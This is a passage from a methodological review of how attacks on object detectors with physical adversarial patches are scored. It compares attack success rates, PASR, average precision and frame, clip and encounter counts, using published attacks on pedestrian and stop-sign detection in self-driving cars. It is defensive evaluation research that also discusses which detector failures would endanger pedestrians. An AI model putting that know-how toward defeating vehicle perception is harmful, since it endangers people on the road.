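The type of failure also depends on the images. On the Waymo street scenes, GDINO-Tiny's cASR was 62.1%, almost the same as on the validation images, but the share with no box fell from 49.4% to 8.8%. Boxes on the patch rose from 3.4% to 16.6%, and boxes on neither the patch nor the target rose from 10.8% to 36.7%. For InternVL3-2B, missing boxes also fell, from 56.7% to 4.6%, while boxes on neither rose from 1.0% to 29.5%. Most of both models' failures on the street scenes involve a box, so the choice of τ probably matters more there. YOLO11s still failed mostly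 by returning no box.

### Counting only people whom no box touches

Cao and colleagues argue that both mAP and ASR exaggerate the danger to pedestrians. A patch can split a person's box into several fragments, or leave one box that covers only the upper body. The researchers show images in which mAP is almost zero even though the detector has put at least one box on every person. They argue that a car would still slow down or stop for these boxes, so the attack has not created a real hazard.

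The Practical Attack Success Rate (PASR) is a proposed alternative measure. Let B(x) be the reference boxes in image x, which here are the detector's own boxes on the clean image, and let D(x′) be the boxes it reports after the attack.

hidden(b) = 1 if IoU(b, d) = 0 for every d in D(x′), and 0 otherwise

success(x) = 1 if hidden(b) = 1 for at least one b in B(x), and 0 otherwise

PASR = (1/T) Σ success(x)

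T is the number of images in which the detector finds at least one person before the attack. Read literally, the formula doesn't restrict D to "person" boxes, so even a "teddy bear" box on a pedestrian would make the attack fail for that person.

The PASR differs from the ordinary ASR in two ways, and they pull in opposite directions. Requiring zero overlap makes it harder for a person to count as hidden. Counting an image as soon as one person in it is hidden makes success easier. Suppose two patches each act on ten images with four people in each:

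| | Patch X | Patch Y |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in every image | All four people have only a head-and-chest box | One person has no box, and the other three have correct ones |
| ASR at τ = 0.5 | 100% | 25% |
| People whom no box touches | 0% | 25% |
| PASR | 0% | 100% |

In crowded images, even a weak patch can have a high PASR. If each of five people has a 10% chance of disappearing completely, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%.

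The PASR is therefore sometimes higher than the ASR, although its overlap rule is stricter. When Cao and colleagues trained their attack, P3A, on YOLOv4-tiny and tested it on YOLOv5, the PASR averaged 47.04% over eight datasets and the ASR 40.28%. The PASR can only be higher because it counts images instead of people, since the zero-overlap rule can't increase the number of hidden people. A patch of random noise also had a higher PASR than ASR on seven of the eight detectors in their main comparison, and its PASR ranged from 16% to 23%.

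On INRIA, a collection of everyday photographs of people, the difference usually went the other way. P3A trained on YOLOv3 had an average ASR of 60.45% against other detectors, but a PASR of 27.23%. Many of the people counted as hidden under the ordinary rule must still have had a box touching them.

Attacks can also rank differently under the two measures. Here are some results from Cao and colleagues, again averaged over eight datasets. T-SEA is the earlier attack that P3A is based on, and AdvTshirt is Xu and colleagues' pattern. A lower mAP means a stronger attack.

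| Trained on | Tested on | Patch | PASR | ASR | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv3-tiny | T-SEA | 80.09% | 85.28% | 10.83% |
| YOLOv3-tiny | YOLOv3-tiny | P3A | 75.34% | 92.09% | 3.21% |
| – | Faster R-CNN | Random noise | 23.07% | 17.04% | 82.50% |
| YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | AdvTshirt | 44.91% | 36.50% | 62.86% |
| YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | T-SEA | 26.03% | 32.41% | 53.39% |
| YOLOv2 | Faster R-CNN | P3A | 47.46% | 52.55% | 27.00% |

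On YOLOv3-tiny, P3A is the stronger attack by mAP and ASR, but T-SEA is stronger by PASR, even though P3A's training goal was chosen with PASR in mind. That goal is to reduce each box's confidence multiplied by its IoU with the largest person.

Cao and colleagues compare 15 patches on Faster R-CNN. T-SEA causes the second-largest drop in mAP but ranks 14th by PASR, ahead of only the random-noise patch. AdvTshirt reduces mAP less than T-SEA but has a much higher PASR.

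Cao and colleagues take such disagreements as evidence that mAP overstates how well attacks work. That may be right, but the PASR alone can't show it, because T-SEA may instead leave more people with fragments of a box, or the people it hides completely may be concentrated in fewer images. The share of people whom no box touches is missing. With it, readers could compare the overlap rules person by person, and then see separately the effect of counting whole images.

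### Whether a box that touches a pedestrian makes a car brake

The case for the PASR depends on how a vehicle responds to a poor box. If it brakes for any "person" box in its path, a box around the head and chest is enough to make it brake, and an ASR at τ = 0.5 counts harmless errors as successful attacks. AdvTexture's 99.98% would then be a serious exaggeration. Cao and colleagues argue that a car can injure someone even if its detector finds everyone else, so hiding one person counts as a successful attack. They cite a US rule on automatic emergency braking that they say requires cars to pass every test. That requirement supports counting one miss as a failure, but it doesn't show that a car will brake for any box that touches a pedestrian.

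Requiring zero overlap is also an extreme test, because the attack fails if a box shares a single pixel with the pedestrian, even when that box belongs to a person standing beside them or to a false detection on a lamp post. The vehicle might brake for that box, but it might also steer around it and into the hidden pedestrian. The argument is about pedestrians near the car's path, but the formula gives the same weight to someone far away on the pavement.

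A box in the wrong place can also mislead a system about distance. Liang and colleagues point out that a box on the patch has the size of the patch, so any distance calculated from the size of the box will be wrong. With a simple camera model,

distance = focal length in pixels × real height / height of the box in pixels

Suppose the focal length is 1,000 pixels and the pedestrian from the opening example is 1.7 metres tall. The correct box is 300 pixels tall and gives a distance of 5.7 metres. The head-and-chest box gives 13 metres, and the box on the patch gives 34 metres. Under the PASR, all three boxes count as detections, but a car that relies on this calculation could brake much too late in the last case. A car that measures distance with lidar would not make this error.

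Liang and colleagues rank these failures by danger in almost the opposite order from Cao and colleagues. They consider a missing box the least dangerous because the rest of the system can detect that the model returned nothing, whereas a well-formed box in the wrong place may look like a correct detection. This makes sense for a vision-language model asked to locate a person known to be there, but it is less convincing for a pedestrian detector on a car, because an empty list is also the correct output for an empty road.

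Neither group tested its assumption on a vehicle that brakes in response to a detector. Cao and colleagues filmed a pedestrian from a moving car and ran the detectors on the video, while Liang and colleagues worked only with digital images. Until someone runs such a test, the choice of τ has to depend on what the system does with a box. A surveillance camera that raises an alarm for any "person" box responds to a box around part of a person as readily as to one around the whole person, so a τ of 0.1 suits it better than 0.5. For a robot that uses the edges of the box to plan its movements, a person isn't safely detected if the box covers only the head and chest, so an attack that only shifts or shrinks boxes is a threat.

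## Average precision as a measure of attack strength

Average precision (AP) summarises a detector's output across all confidence thresholds, so a researcher who reports it doesn't have to choose a threshold γ. Many papers on physical attacks give the fall in AP, or in its mean over classes (mAP), as their main result. However, AP doesn't measure the share of people hidden, and an attack can hide everyone from a detector at the threshold used in practice without changing the detector's AP.

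### How to compute AP

Suppose a set of test images contains four people, and the detector reports five "person" boxes. The researcher sorts the boxes by score, regardless of which image they come from. A box is true if it matches a person whom no earlier box has matched, and false otherwise. The researcher then works down the list and updates precision and recall after each box:

| Score | True or false | Precision so far | Recall so far |
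|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | True | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.8 | False | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| 0.7 | True | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| 0.6 | True | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 0.5 | False | 3/5 = 0.60 | 3/4 = 0.75 |

Each row shows the precision and recall at a γ equal to that row's score. AP is the area under the curve through these points. The curve is jagged, because each false box lowers precision and the next true box raises it again. The usual remedy is interpolation, which sets the precision at each level of recall to the highest value reached at that recall or any higher one. If rₖ is the recall after the k-th true box and pₖ is the interpolated precision there, then

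AP = Σₖ (rₖ − rₖ₋₁) · pₖ

In the example, the three people found contribute 0.25 × 1, 0.25 × 0.75 and 0.25 × 0.75, and the fourth person contributes nothing, so AP is 0.625. Without interpolation, the middle term would use 0.67 instead of 0.75, and AP would be 0.60.

Precision is never above 1, so AP can't exceed the highest recall in the list. An AP of 0.625 therefore means that at least 62.5% of the people have a matching box somewhere in the list, but that box may have a very low score.

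### Averages over overlap thresholds and classes

Whether a predicted box counts as a true positive depends on the overlap threshold, τ. Papers write AP50 or AP@0.5 for AP at τ = 0.5, and AP50:95 for the mean AP over the ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05.

Suppose a patch shifts every person's box sideways by a fifth of its width, which gives an IoU of 0.67. Each box still matches at the thresholds 0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65, but not at the six higher ones. If there are no false boxes, AP50 stays at 1 while AP50:95 falls from 1 to 0.4.

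Because mAP averages AP over all classes, it may barely fall when an attack affects only one class. If a detector has 80 classes and an attack cuts the AP for stop signs from 95% to zero, its mAP falls by only 1.2 percentage points.

The average can also hide a class that resists the attack. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) describes a patch that suppresses detections throughout an image without covering any of the objects. In one digital test, it reduced YOLOv3's mAP to 7.2%, but the AP for people was still 23.06%. The "toaster" class had an AP of zero even without the patch, so including it in the average made the measured drop smaller.

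### Hiding everyone without changing AP

Suppose a detector finds four people and reports no false boxes. A patch then lowers all four scores:

| | Scores | AP | Recall at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the patch | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 1 | 100% |
| With the patch | 0.38, 0.36, 0.34, 0.32 | 1 | 0% |

In both rows, precision is 1 after every box and recall reaches 1, so AP doesn't change. But at γ = 0.5 the detector no longer reports anyone, so the hiding ASR is 100%.

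AP depends only on the order of the scores, so lowering a person's score changes AP only if it moves that person below a false box. Suppose the detector also gives a lamp post a score of 0.35. Without the patch, the lamp post ranks last and AP is 1. With the patch, it ranks third and AP falls to 0.9. If there are instead ten false boxes with scores between 0.4 and 0.7, then without the patch they all rank below the people, and AP is again 1. With the patch, they all rank above the people, and AP falls to 4/14, or 0.29.

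The patch has the same effect on the same four people in each case, but AP drops by zero, 10 or 71 points depending on what else in the images the detector mistakes for people. A researcher could therefore increase the drop by adding cluttered street scenes with nobody in them.

Real patches won't lower every score in such an orderly way, but some lower the scores of far more detections than they remove. The patch that Liang and colleagues trained against GDINO-Tiny did this.

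### Halving AP without hiding anyone

Suppose the four people keep their scores of 0.95 to 0.80, but an attack adds four false boxes with scores above 0.95. Precision at the four people is then 1/5, 2/6, 3/7 and 4/8. Interpolation raises all four values to 0.5, so AP is 0.5, whereas without interpolation it would be 0.37. The detector still finds everyone, so the hiding ASR at a γ of 0.5 is zero.

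If the four false boxes score 0.75 instead, they rank below the people and AP stays at 1. It would stay at 1 even with a hundred such boxes, although a detector with a γ of 0.5 would report them all. False alarms therefore lower AP only if they outrank at least one real detection. A fabrication attack could fill an empty road with false pedestrians that have moderate confidence scores and not change AP.

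### Discarding low scores before computing AP

An evaluation program may discard boxes below some score before it computes AP. The patch reduced the four people's scores to between 0.32 and 0.38, so a cut-off of 0.001 keeps all four boxes and AP is 1. A cut-off of 0.35 keeps two, and AP is 0.5. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps none, and AP is 0. The cut-off is a confidence threshold, so the result again depends on a choice that AP was supposed to make unnecessary.

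Lee and Kolter found that the cut-off, τ, considerably affected mAP in the YOLOv3 program they used, and they measured mAP at three values of τ. They report that 0.1 is the setting for validation and 0.5 is the default for real-time detection. The table gives their digital results at τ = 0.5 for their own patch and for DPatch, an earlier attack. Both patches use only colours that a real image can contain.

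| Cut-off | No patch | DPatch | Their own patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4% | 39.6% | 13.8% |
| 0.1 | 50.3% | 34.7% | 10.4% |
| 0.5 | 40.9% | 26.8% | 7.2% |

With no patch in the image, raising the cut-off from 0.001 to 0.5 lowers the mAP by 14.5 points, nearly as much as DPatch lowers it at a cut-off of 0.001. A clean mAP and an attacked mAP are therefore comparable only if both were measured at the same cut-off. The two patches rank in the same order at all three settings.

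### Drops in points and relative drops

A fall in mAP from 50% to 25% is a drop of 25 percentage points and a relative drop of 50%:

drop in points = AP without the attack − AP with the attack

relative drop = drop in points / AP without the attack

For the results above, the two measures move in opposite directions as the cut-off rises:

| Cut-off | DPatch, points | DPatch, relative | Their own patch, points | Their own patch, relative |
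|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 15.8 | 28.5% | 41.6 | 75.1% |
| 0.1 | 15.6 | 31.0% | 39.9 | 79.3% |
| 0.5 | 14.1 | 34.5% | 33.7 | 82.4% |

With a higher cut-off, both patches cause a smaller drop in AP points but a larger drop relative to the clean AP. A drop in points can't be larger than the clean AP, so a poor detector limits how strong an attack can look. A relative drop can reach 100% whatever the clean AP, but it exaggerates small changes when the clean AP is low. The two measures are equal when the reference boxes are the detector's own output on clean images, because the clean AP is then 100%.

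Papers often use a percent sign both for drops in percentage points and for relative drops. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that training on its images improves existing defences "by 15.09% AP@0.5". The paper's results show that this figure is the mean of 21 differences in percentage points, for three defences against seven attacks. The mean AP before retraining was 56.7%, so the relative improvement is about 27%. One case, in which AP rose from 4.17% to 71.29%, accounts for about a fifth of the total gain.

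### Papers that mix AP with other measures

*The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2021) describes a transparent sticker for a camera lens. Its faint coloured spots make a detector miss stop signs but still find most other objects. According to the introduction, the sticker lowered the AP for stop signs by 42.47% digitally and 42.27% physically. The two figures measure different things, so their closeness does not show that printing the sticker barely weakened the attack.

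In the digital test, AP fell from 95.17% to 52.7%, a drop of 42.47 percentage points, or 44.6% of its original value. In the physical test, the researchers put the sticker on a webcam and filmed a screen showing driving videos. They calculated a "fooling rate", the share of stop signs for which the detector gave no box with a score above 0.4. This is a hiding ASR at a γ of 0.4, and the reference boxes are the detector's output without the sticker.

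The digital hiding rate could have been higher or lower than 42.27%. Zolfi and colleagues seem to have discarded boxes below 0.4 before computing AP. If so, at least 52.7% of the signs still had a matching box above 0.4, because AP can't exceed recall, so the digital attack hid at most 47.3% of them. It may have hidden far fewer if false boxes caused part of the drop in AP. The physical figure should also be compared with that of the control, a sticker with randomly placed spots, which had a fooling rate of 20.57%.

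In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim that their patch, TriPatch, has a higher attack success rate than existing methods. They base this claim on a comparison of mAP, with the detector's clean output as the reference. They attack only the "person" class, so their mAP appears to be the AP for that class. TriPatch reduced mAP to 0.89% on YOLOv2, compared with 1.73% for T-SEA, and to 11.98% on YOLOv3, compared with 13.52% for the next-best method.

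TriPatch is trained to lower the scores of "person" boxes, move the boxes away from the people, and disrupt non-maximum suppression. Any of these effects could lower AP, so an mAP of 0.89% doesn't show how many people had no box. Cao and colleagues' objection that mAP overstates hiding applies here. A gap of 1.5 points is also small enough that ranking the attacks by hiding rate could reverse their order.

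Yan and colleagues report success rates for physical tests of TriPatch, in which volunteers wore printed patches at three distances and three angles. But they don't define success for these tests, and they give no physical results for the earlier attacks. Each combination of distance and angle had only 20 trials, so even 18 successes would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%.

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024) measure their two patches differently. They photographed a few household objects and a picture of a person in a fixed indoor scene. For a "global" patch, which can lie anywhere in the scene, they measured YOLOv3's mAP. For a "local" patch, which has to overlap its target, they measured YOLOv5's confidence in that object. Because both the measure and the detector differ, these results can't show which patch is stronger.

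The local results do show how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives the mean confidence for six objects:

| Object | Without the patch | With the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a person | 0.704 | 0.192 |
| Cup | 0.781 | 0 |
| Plant | 0.814 | 0.514 |
| Bottle | 0.670 | 0 |
| Spoon | 0.768 | 0.162 |
| Tennis racket | 0.915 | 0.134 |

Suppose these means were the scores in a single test with no false boxes. Each class has only one object, so its AP is 1 if the object has a matching box and 0 if it doesn't. With a score cut-off close to zero, four of the six objects are still detected and mAP falls from 1 to 0.67. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the plant is still detected and mAP falls to 0.17.

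The paper's abstract also mentions a discrepancy of up to 64% between physical and digital performance. This comes from a test of the global patch under coloured light, where mAP was 0.4 in the real scene and 0.14 in a digital imitation of it. The 26-point difference is about 65% of 0.4 with these rounded values. That percentage is relative to the detector's remaining mAP, not to the patch's effect. If the clean mAP was 1, the patch lowered it by 60 points physically and 86 digitally, so it kept about 70% of its digital effect.

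### Average recall, and a success rate computed from AP

*PADetBench* tests 23 physical attacks and 48 detectors in simulated scenes, with mean average recall (mAR) as its main measure. It justifies this choice by the attacker's goal, which is to maximise the detector's error rate. When an object is present, the error is a miss, so the error rate is one minus recall.

The argument works for hiding attacks. If an attack adds four false boxes but hides nobody, recall stays the same, as it should. But recall would not measure any of the effect of a fabrication attack, which aims to add false boxes.

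Average recall doesn't solve the problem of weak detections. It normally counts matching boxes regardless of their score, up to a maximum number of boxes per image. The four people with scores between 0.38 and 0.32 would all count as found unless a cut-off removed them first.

*PADetBench* then defines the success rate as

ASR = 1 − M_attack / M_clean

where M can be mAP or mAR. This is a relative drop under another name. For the two invented attacks above, it gives these results:

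| Attack | ASR from AP | ASR from recall, any score | ASR from recall at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers four people's scores to 0.38–0.32 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Adds four false boxes above the real ones | 50% | 0% | 0% |

When M is recall for one class, the formula gives the share of previously found objects that the attack hides, provided the detector finds no new ones under attack. The result isn't a share of objects or trials when M is AP, so the 50% in the table isn't an attack success rate in the ordinary sense.

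*PADetBench* bases its main rates on mAR50. Most attacks on person detection scored below 20%, often lower than the original papers claimed. It attributes the gap to newer detectors and harder test conditions. If its recall includes low-scoring boxes, that would also lower its rates relative to papers that use a γ of 0.5.

The May 2025 version of the paper also describes the 50 in mAP50 as "the confidence threshold of 0.5", and 50:95 as a range of confidence thresholds. In standard usage, both refer to IoU. The mistake affects the paper's reasoning, because it recommends the 50:95 measures for attacks that greatly reduce an object's score but leave it above the confidence threshold, and averaging over IoU thresholds can't reveal such a fall. If the boxes of the four people whose scores fell fit perfectly, their AP50:95 is 1 both with and without the patch.

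The numbers themselves probably use IoU, because the benchmark runs on MMDetection, a standard detection toolbox. Averaging over confidence thresholds, as Hu and colleagues do for mASR, would fit the paper's stated purpose better.

### The case for AP

In the example of the four weakened people, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.3 would let the detector find all four again without any false alarms. The AP of 1 correctly shows that the detector can still tell people from the background, and that the failure lies in the threshold. AP is therefore a good measure of what a patch does to a detector whose operator can adjust γ. Recall at the working point better describes a system already in use, where γ stays fixed when a pedestrian wears a patch.

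AP also allows a fairer comparison between detectors whose scores are on different scales, as long as the cut-off is low enough to keep nearly all the boxes. It partly reflects false alarms, which a hiding rate does not measure. Because detection researchers already report AP for clean images, it is often the only figure that an attack paper shares with earlier work.

A large benchmark of patch defences by Zheng and colleagues provides some evidence for AP. It covers 11 defences and 13 attacks, with 94,000 images of 94 kinds of patch. Some earlier studies judged a defence by how accurately it located the patch. The benchmark compares that accuracy with the AP for detecting people after the defence has processed the image, and with an attack success rate.

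A defence called NAPGuard located patches most accurately. NutNet was only average at this but had the lowest attack success rate. These are the AP results at τ = 0.5 for NutNet, NAPGuard and a third defence, PAD, across 11 detectors:

| Defence | Mean AP for people | Lowest AP for people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.74% | – |
| NutNet | 76.53% | 55.79% |
| PAD | 76.12% | 40.99% |
| NAPGuard | 75.94% | 46.93% |

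The three means are too close to separate the defences, but NutNet's worst result is almost 9 points better than NAPGuard's.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the AP of the attacked object is a better guide to a defence's performance than its accuracy in locating patches. This conclusion is partly circular, because they use AP and the attack success rate to define good performance. The agreement between those two measures is more informative, but the paper's main text doesn't define the success rate.

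There is stronger evidence against judging a defence by how well it locates patches. Against DM-NAP, a natural-looking patch, NAPGuard's masks overlapped the patch by 35%, but the AP for people rose only from 71.23% to 74.01%. PAD's masks overlapped it by only 18.6%, but AP rose to 84.59%. A defence can also damage the rest of the image. In physical tests, PAD sometimes mistook people for patches, and on YOLOv7 the mean AP was lower with NutNet (63.66%) than with no defence (65.14%).

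AP reflects this damage because it is computed from the detector's final output. A hiding rate measured at the detector's operating point would reflect it too, so the benchmark supports measuring the final output more strongly than it supports choosing AP over a success rate.

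## What is counted: frames, objects, clips or encounters

Suppose a researcher films someone in an adversarial shirt three times. In the first clip, the person stands in front of the camera for 800 frames, and the detector misses them in every frame. In the other two, the person walks past in 100 frames. The detector misses them in 10 frames of one clip and in none of the other. The same footage gives three success rates:

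| Method | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Pool the frames of all the clips | (800 + 10 + 0) / 1,000 | 81% |
| Average the rates of the three clips | (100% + 10% + 0%) / 3 | 36.7% |
| Count the clips in which the detector misses the person in most frames | 1 / 3 | 33% |

If there are J clips, and the attack succeeds in kⱼ of the nⱼ frames of clip j, the formulas are

pooled ASR = Σ kⱼ / Σ nⱼ

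clip-averaged ASR = (1/J) Σ kⱼ / nⱼ

clip-level ASR = (1/J) Σ 1[kⱼ / nⱼ > 0.5]

Pooling weights each clip by its length, so 80% of the first result comes from one person standing still. A second shirt that hides its wearer in 60% of the frames of every clip would score lower than the first on pooled frames (60% against 81%), but higher on the clip average (60% against 36.7%) and the clip-level rate (100% against 33%). If a single detection sets off an alarm, a clip counts as a success only if the detector misses the person in every frame. The first shirt then succeeds in one clip of three and the second in none.

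Each unit answers a different question:

| Unit | One trial | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | One image from a video | In what share of the footage does the model fail? |
| Object | One person or sign in one image | How often does the model miss or misread an attacked object? |
| Image | A whole image, with however many objects | How often does an image contain the chosen failure? |
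| Clip | One continuous recording | How reliably does the attack work from one recording to the next? |
| Encounter | One whole approach or pass | How often does the attack change what the system does? |

An encounter lasts from the moment the object comes into range until it has passed. The camera operator chooses when a clip starts and ends, so a clip may cover only part of an encounter.

### Frame counts in early video tests

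Researchers who filmed physical attacks have mostly counted frames. *Seeing isn't Believing* (2018), which describes tests with stickers on a real stop sign, defines the success rate as the fraction of video frames in which the attack fools the detector.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, tried to hide a stop sign either with a full-size printed poster or with two rectangular stickers. They filmed several seconds of each approach, starting 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign and stopping when no part of it was in view. Their results include the frame counts:

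| Detector and place | Poster | Stickers |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, indoors | 202/236 (85.6%) | 210/247 (85.0%) |
| YOLOv2, outdoors | 156/215 (72.5%) | 146/230 (63.5%) |
| Faster R-CNN, indoors | 189/220 (85.9%) | 146/248 (58.9%) |
| Faster R-CNN, outdoors | 84/209 (40.2%) | 47/249 (18.9%) |

The counts show how little footage each percentage comes from. The paper says that both detectors processed the same videos, but the totals differ in every pair, so some frames must have been included in one count and not the other.

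During the approach, YOLOv2 found the sign very often once the stickers began to leave the camera's view, so the attack's success rate depends on when the recording stops. If the last 30 frames of the outdoor video were all failures, stopping before them would have raised the rate from 63.5% (146/230) to 73% (146/200).

The 57% success rate that Xu and colleagues report for their adversarial T-shirt against YOLOv2 is also a percentage of frames, from 24 videos with 928 frames in total. The rate was 64% indoors, 47% outdoors and 59% with people and places that did not appear in the training footage. The overall rate is about 57% whether the frames are pooled or the rates for the three settings are averaged.

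What the actors do matters more. In separate tests, the shirt worked in 63% of frames when the wearer ran in place, 53% when they crouched and 32% when they sat. A film in which the actors sat more would have given a lower rate for the same shirt.

Hu and colleagues tested each of their patterned garments on 192 frames, 32 from each of six videos. Because each video contributes the same number of frames, the success rate over all frames equals the average of the six videos' rates. The wearer turned in a circle, so if the frames are evenly spaced, they are about 11 degrees apart and the result averages over viewing directions. A camera at the end of a corridor mostly films people from the front or back, where the pattern works best, so a detector there would probably miss the wearer more often than this average.

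### Why neighbouring frames are not independent evidence

A person walking at 1.4 metres per second moves less than 5 centimetres between consecutive frames of a 30-frame-per-second video. The pose, the light and the folds in the shirt barely change, so if the attack works in one frame, it will probably work in the next. If each frame counts as a trial, filming at 60 frames per second would double the number of trials but add almost no information.

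A standard correction from survey statistics estimates how many independent trials a set of frames is worth:

effective number of trials = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of frames, m is the number of frames per clip, and ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same clip. If the frames are unrelated, ρ is 0. If all the frames of a clip give the same result, ρ is 1. For the T-shirt, n is 928 and m is about 39:

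| ρ | Effective number of trials | Approximate 95% range around 57% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 928 | ±3 points |
| 0.5 | 47 | ±14 points |
| 1 | 24 | ±20 points |

ρ is unknown, but it could be estimated from the success rate of each clip. Even if ρ is 1, the shirt's lead over the older patch by Thys and colleagues (57% against 18%) is too large to be chance, assuming a similar number of clips for both. Its lead over a version that Xu and colleagues designed without modelling the folds of the cloth (57% against 37%) could be chance if ρ is high.

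The correction can't help with a single recording, because one clip doesn't show how much clips differ. Eykholt and colleagues also made stickers that cause YOLOv2 to detect stop signs where there are none. The share of frames with a false sign ranged from 25% to 79% across separate videos, so a researcher who had filmed only one of them could have reported either figure.

### Scenes with several people

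Counting frames and counting objects give the same result when each frame contains one attacked object. When a frame contains two or more, the researcher has to decide how many the detector must miss for the frame to count as a success.

In this invented example, two people wear the same patch in each of 100 images:

| | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|
| Images with both people hidden | 20 | 40 |
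| Images with exactly one hidden | 50 | 0 |
| Images with neither hidden | 30 | 60 |
| ASR per person | 90/200 = 45% | 80/200 = 40% |
| ASR if any hidden person counts | 70% | 40% |
| ASR only if both are hidden | 20% | 40% |

Patch A is stronger per person and under the "any" rule, while patch B is twice as strong under the "all" rule. The "all" rule fits two burglars who want to pass a camera without setting off an alarm, since both have to be hidden. A car that overlooks only one of two pedestrians may still hit that one, so the "any" rule fits there, and Cao and colleagues base their image-level rule on this reasoning.

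The number of people also affects the two image-level rates. If a patch hides each of N people with probability p, independently of the others, then

ASR under the "any" rule = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

ASR under the "all" rule = pᴺ

If an attack hides each person from the detector independently with a probability of 50%, at least one person is hidden in 75% of images with two people and 97% of images with five. Everyone is hidden in 25% of the two-person images and 3% of the five-person images. Image-level success rates from a crowded street and a quiet one therefore can't be compared, even though the rate per person is 50% in both.

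Counting people gives crowded images more weight, a problem similar to the one with long clips. If a patch hides all nine people in one image and fails on the only person in another, the success rate is 90% per person but 50% when the researcher averages the rates for the two images.

### Missing every second frame, or one unbroken half

An attack success rate (ASR) counted per frame doesn't show whether the failures are scattered or consecutive. If a detector misses a car in 100 of 200 frames of a video shot at 30 frames per second, the ASR is 50% whether it misses every second frame, losing the car for a thirtieth of a second at a time, or misses 100 frames in a row, losing it for over three seconds.

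The difference matters because driving systems don't act on single frames. A tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one track per object and predicts where each object will be next. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) explains that the tracker creates a track only after an object is detected for H frames, and deletes it after R frames without a matching box. The recommended values for video at 30 frames per second are H = 6 and R = 60.

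With these settings, a tracker already following the car bridges all the single-frame gaps. In the other case, it deletes the track after 60 missed frames, so it has no track of the car for the remaining 40 frames and about six more while a new one forms, roughly a second and a half in all.

If the detector misses every second frame from the start, a tracker that requires six detections in a row never creates a track, so the attack succeeds completely. The same pattern of misses would not end a track that already exists.

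Jia and colleagues conclude that an attack that only removes boxes needs a success rate above 98% to erase a tracked object. They get this figure from 59/60, since one detection in 60 frames is enough to keep the track. But erasing the track takes 60 successes in a row, and an overall rate doesn't determine how long the runs of successes are. An attack that succeeds in only 60 consecutive frames of a 1,000-frame clip has a rate of 6% and still deletes the track. If successes are instead independent from frame to frame, a rate of 98.3% gives only a 36% chance of hiding the object throughout a particular 60-frame stretch, and a 90% chance requires a rate of about 99.8%.

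The value of R also affects the 98%. Jia and colleagues say real systems usually use smaller values than recommended, and they also tested R = 5, where five missed frames in a row are enough.

Their own attack can succeed with a very low frame-level ASR. It removes the target vehicle's box and puts a false one slightly to one side, which gives the track a wrong speed and direction. When the real box returns, it is too far from the predicted position to match. They tested this digitally on 20 driving clips, ten with parked vehicles and ten with vehicles moving ahead of the camera. With three attacked frames in a row, it succeeded in nearly 100% of cases, whereas an attack that only removed boxes succeeded in at most about 25% when fewer than R frames were missing. In a 300-frame clip, three successfully attacked frames give a frame-level ASR of 1%.

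### From missed frames to missed stop signs

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks on stop signs make a car drive past the stop line. They reproduced attacks from earlier papers as full-size printed signs and filmed them from the driving lane at distances of 4 to 45 metres. They measured how often each detector found the sign in each of nine distance ranges, using at least 400 frames to calculate each rate.

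These rates went into a driving simulator. The program took the true position of the sign and randomly deleted detections at the measured rate for that distance. A tracker, a route planner and a speed controller handled the rest. The researchers ran each attack ten times at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour:

| Attack and detector | Frame-level ASR | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% | 0 of 30 |
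| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% | 0 of 30 |
| SIB on YOLOv3 | 53.1% | 0 of 30 |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% | 0 of 30 |
| SIB on Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 0 of 30 |

(RP2 is the method that Eykholt and colleagues used for their stop signs. FTE and SIB are two other published attacks.)

Wang and colleagues explain that the tracker had always picked up the sign before the car reached the last point where it could brake in time. At 30 miles per hour, that point is about 15 metres from the sign. Between 15 and 20 metres, YOLOv3 still found the SIB sign in 90.4% of frames.

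The distance figures for YOLOv2 show that its high ASR has another cause as well:

| Distance | Ordinary sign found | RP2 sign found |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 100% | 58.2% |
| 5–10 m | 100% | 90.0% |
| 10–15 m | 71.3% | 76.2% |
| 15–20 m | 31.3% | 34.6% |
| 20–25 m | 0% | 0.1% |
| 25–45 m (four ranges) | 0% | 0% |
| Mean of the nine ranges | 33.6% | 28.8% |

The 71.2% is 100% minus the 28.8% in the last row. By the same calculation, YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign 66.4% of the time, mostly because the sign was too far away. The attack therefore raised the miss rate by about five percentage points, and between 10 and 20 metres the detector found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

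The camera's path also changed the result. When Wang and colleagues repeated RP2's outdoor test, which covers the last 30 feet before the sign, they measured an ASR of 61.0%, close to the original 63.5%. With the camera in the driving lane, the attack hid the sign in 10% of frames taken 5 to 10 metres away. They note that earlier researchers moved the camera straight towards the sign, whereas a car drives past a sign at the side of the road.

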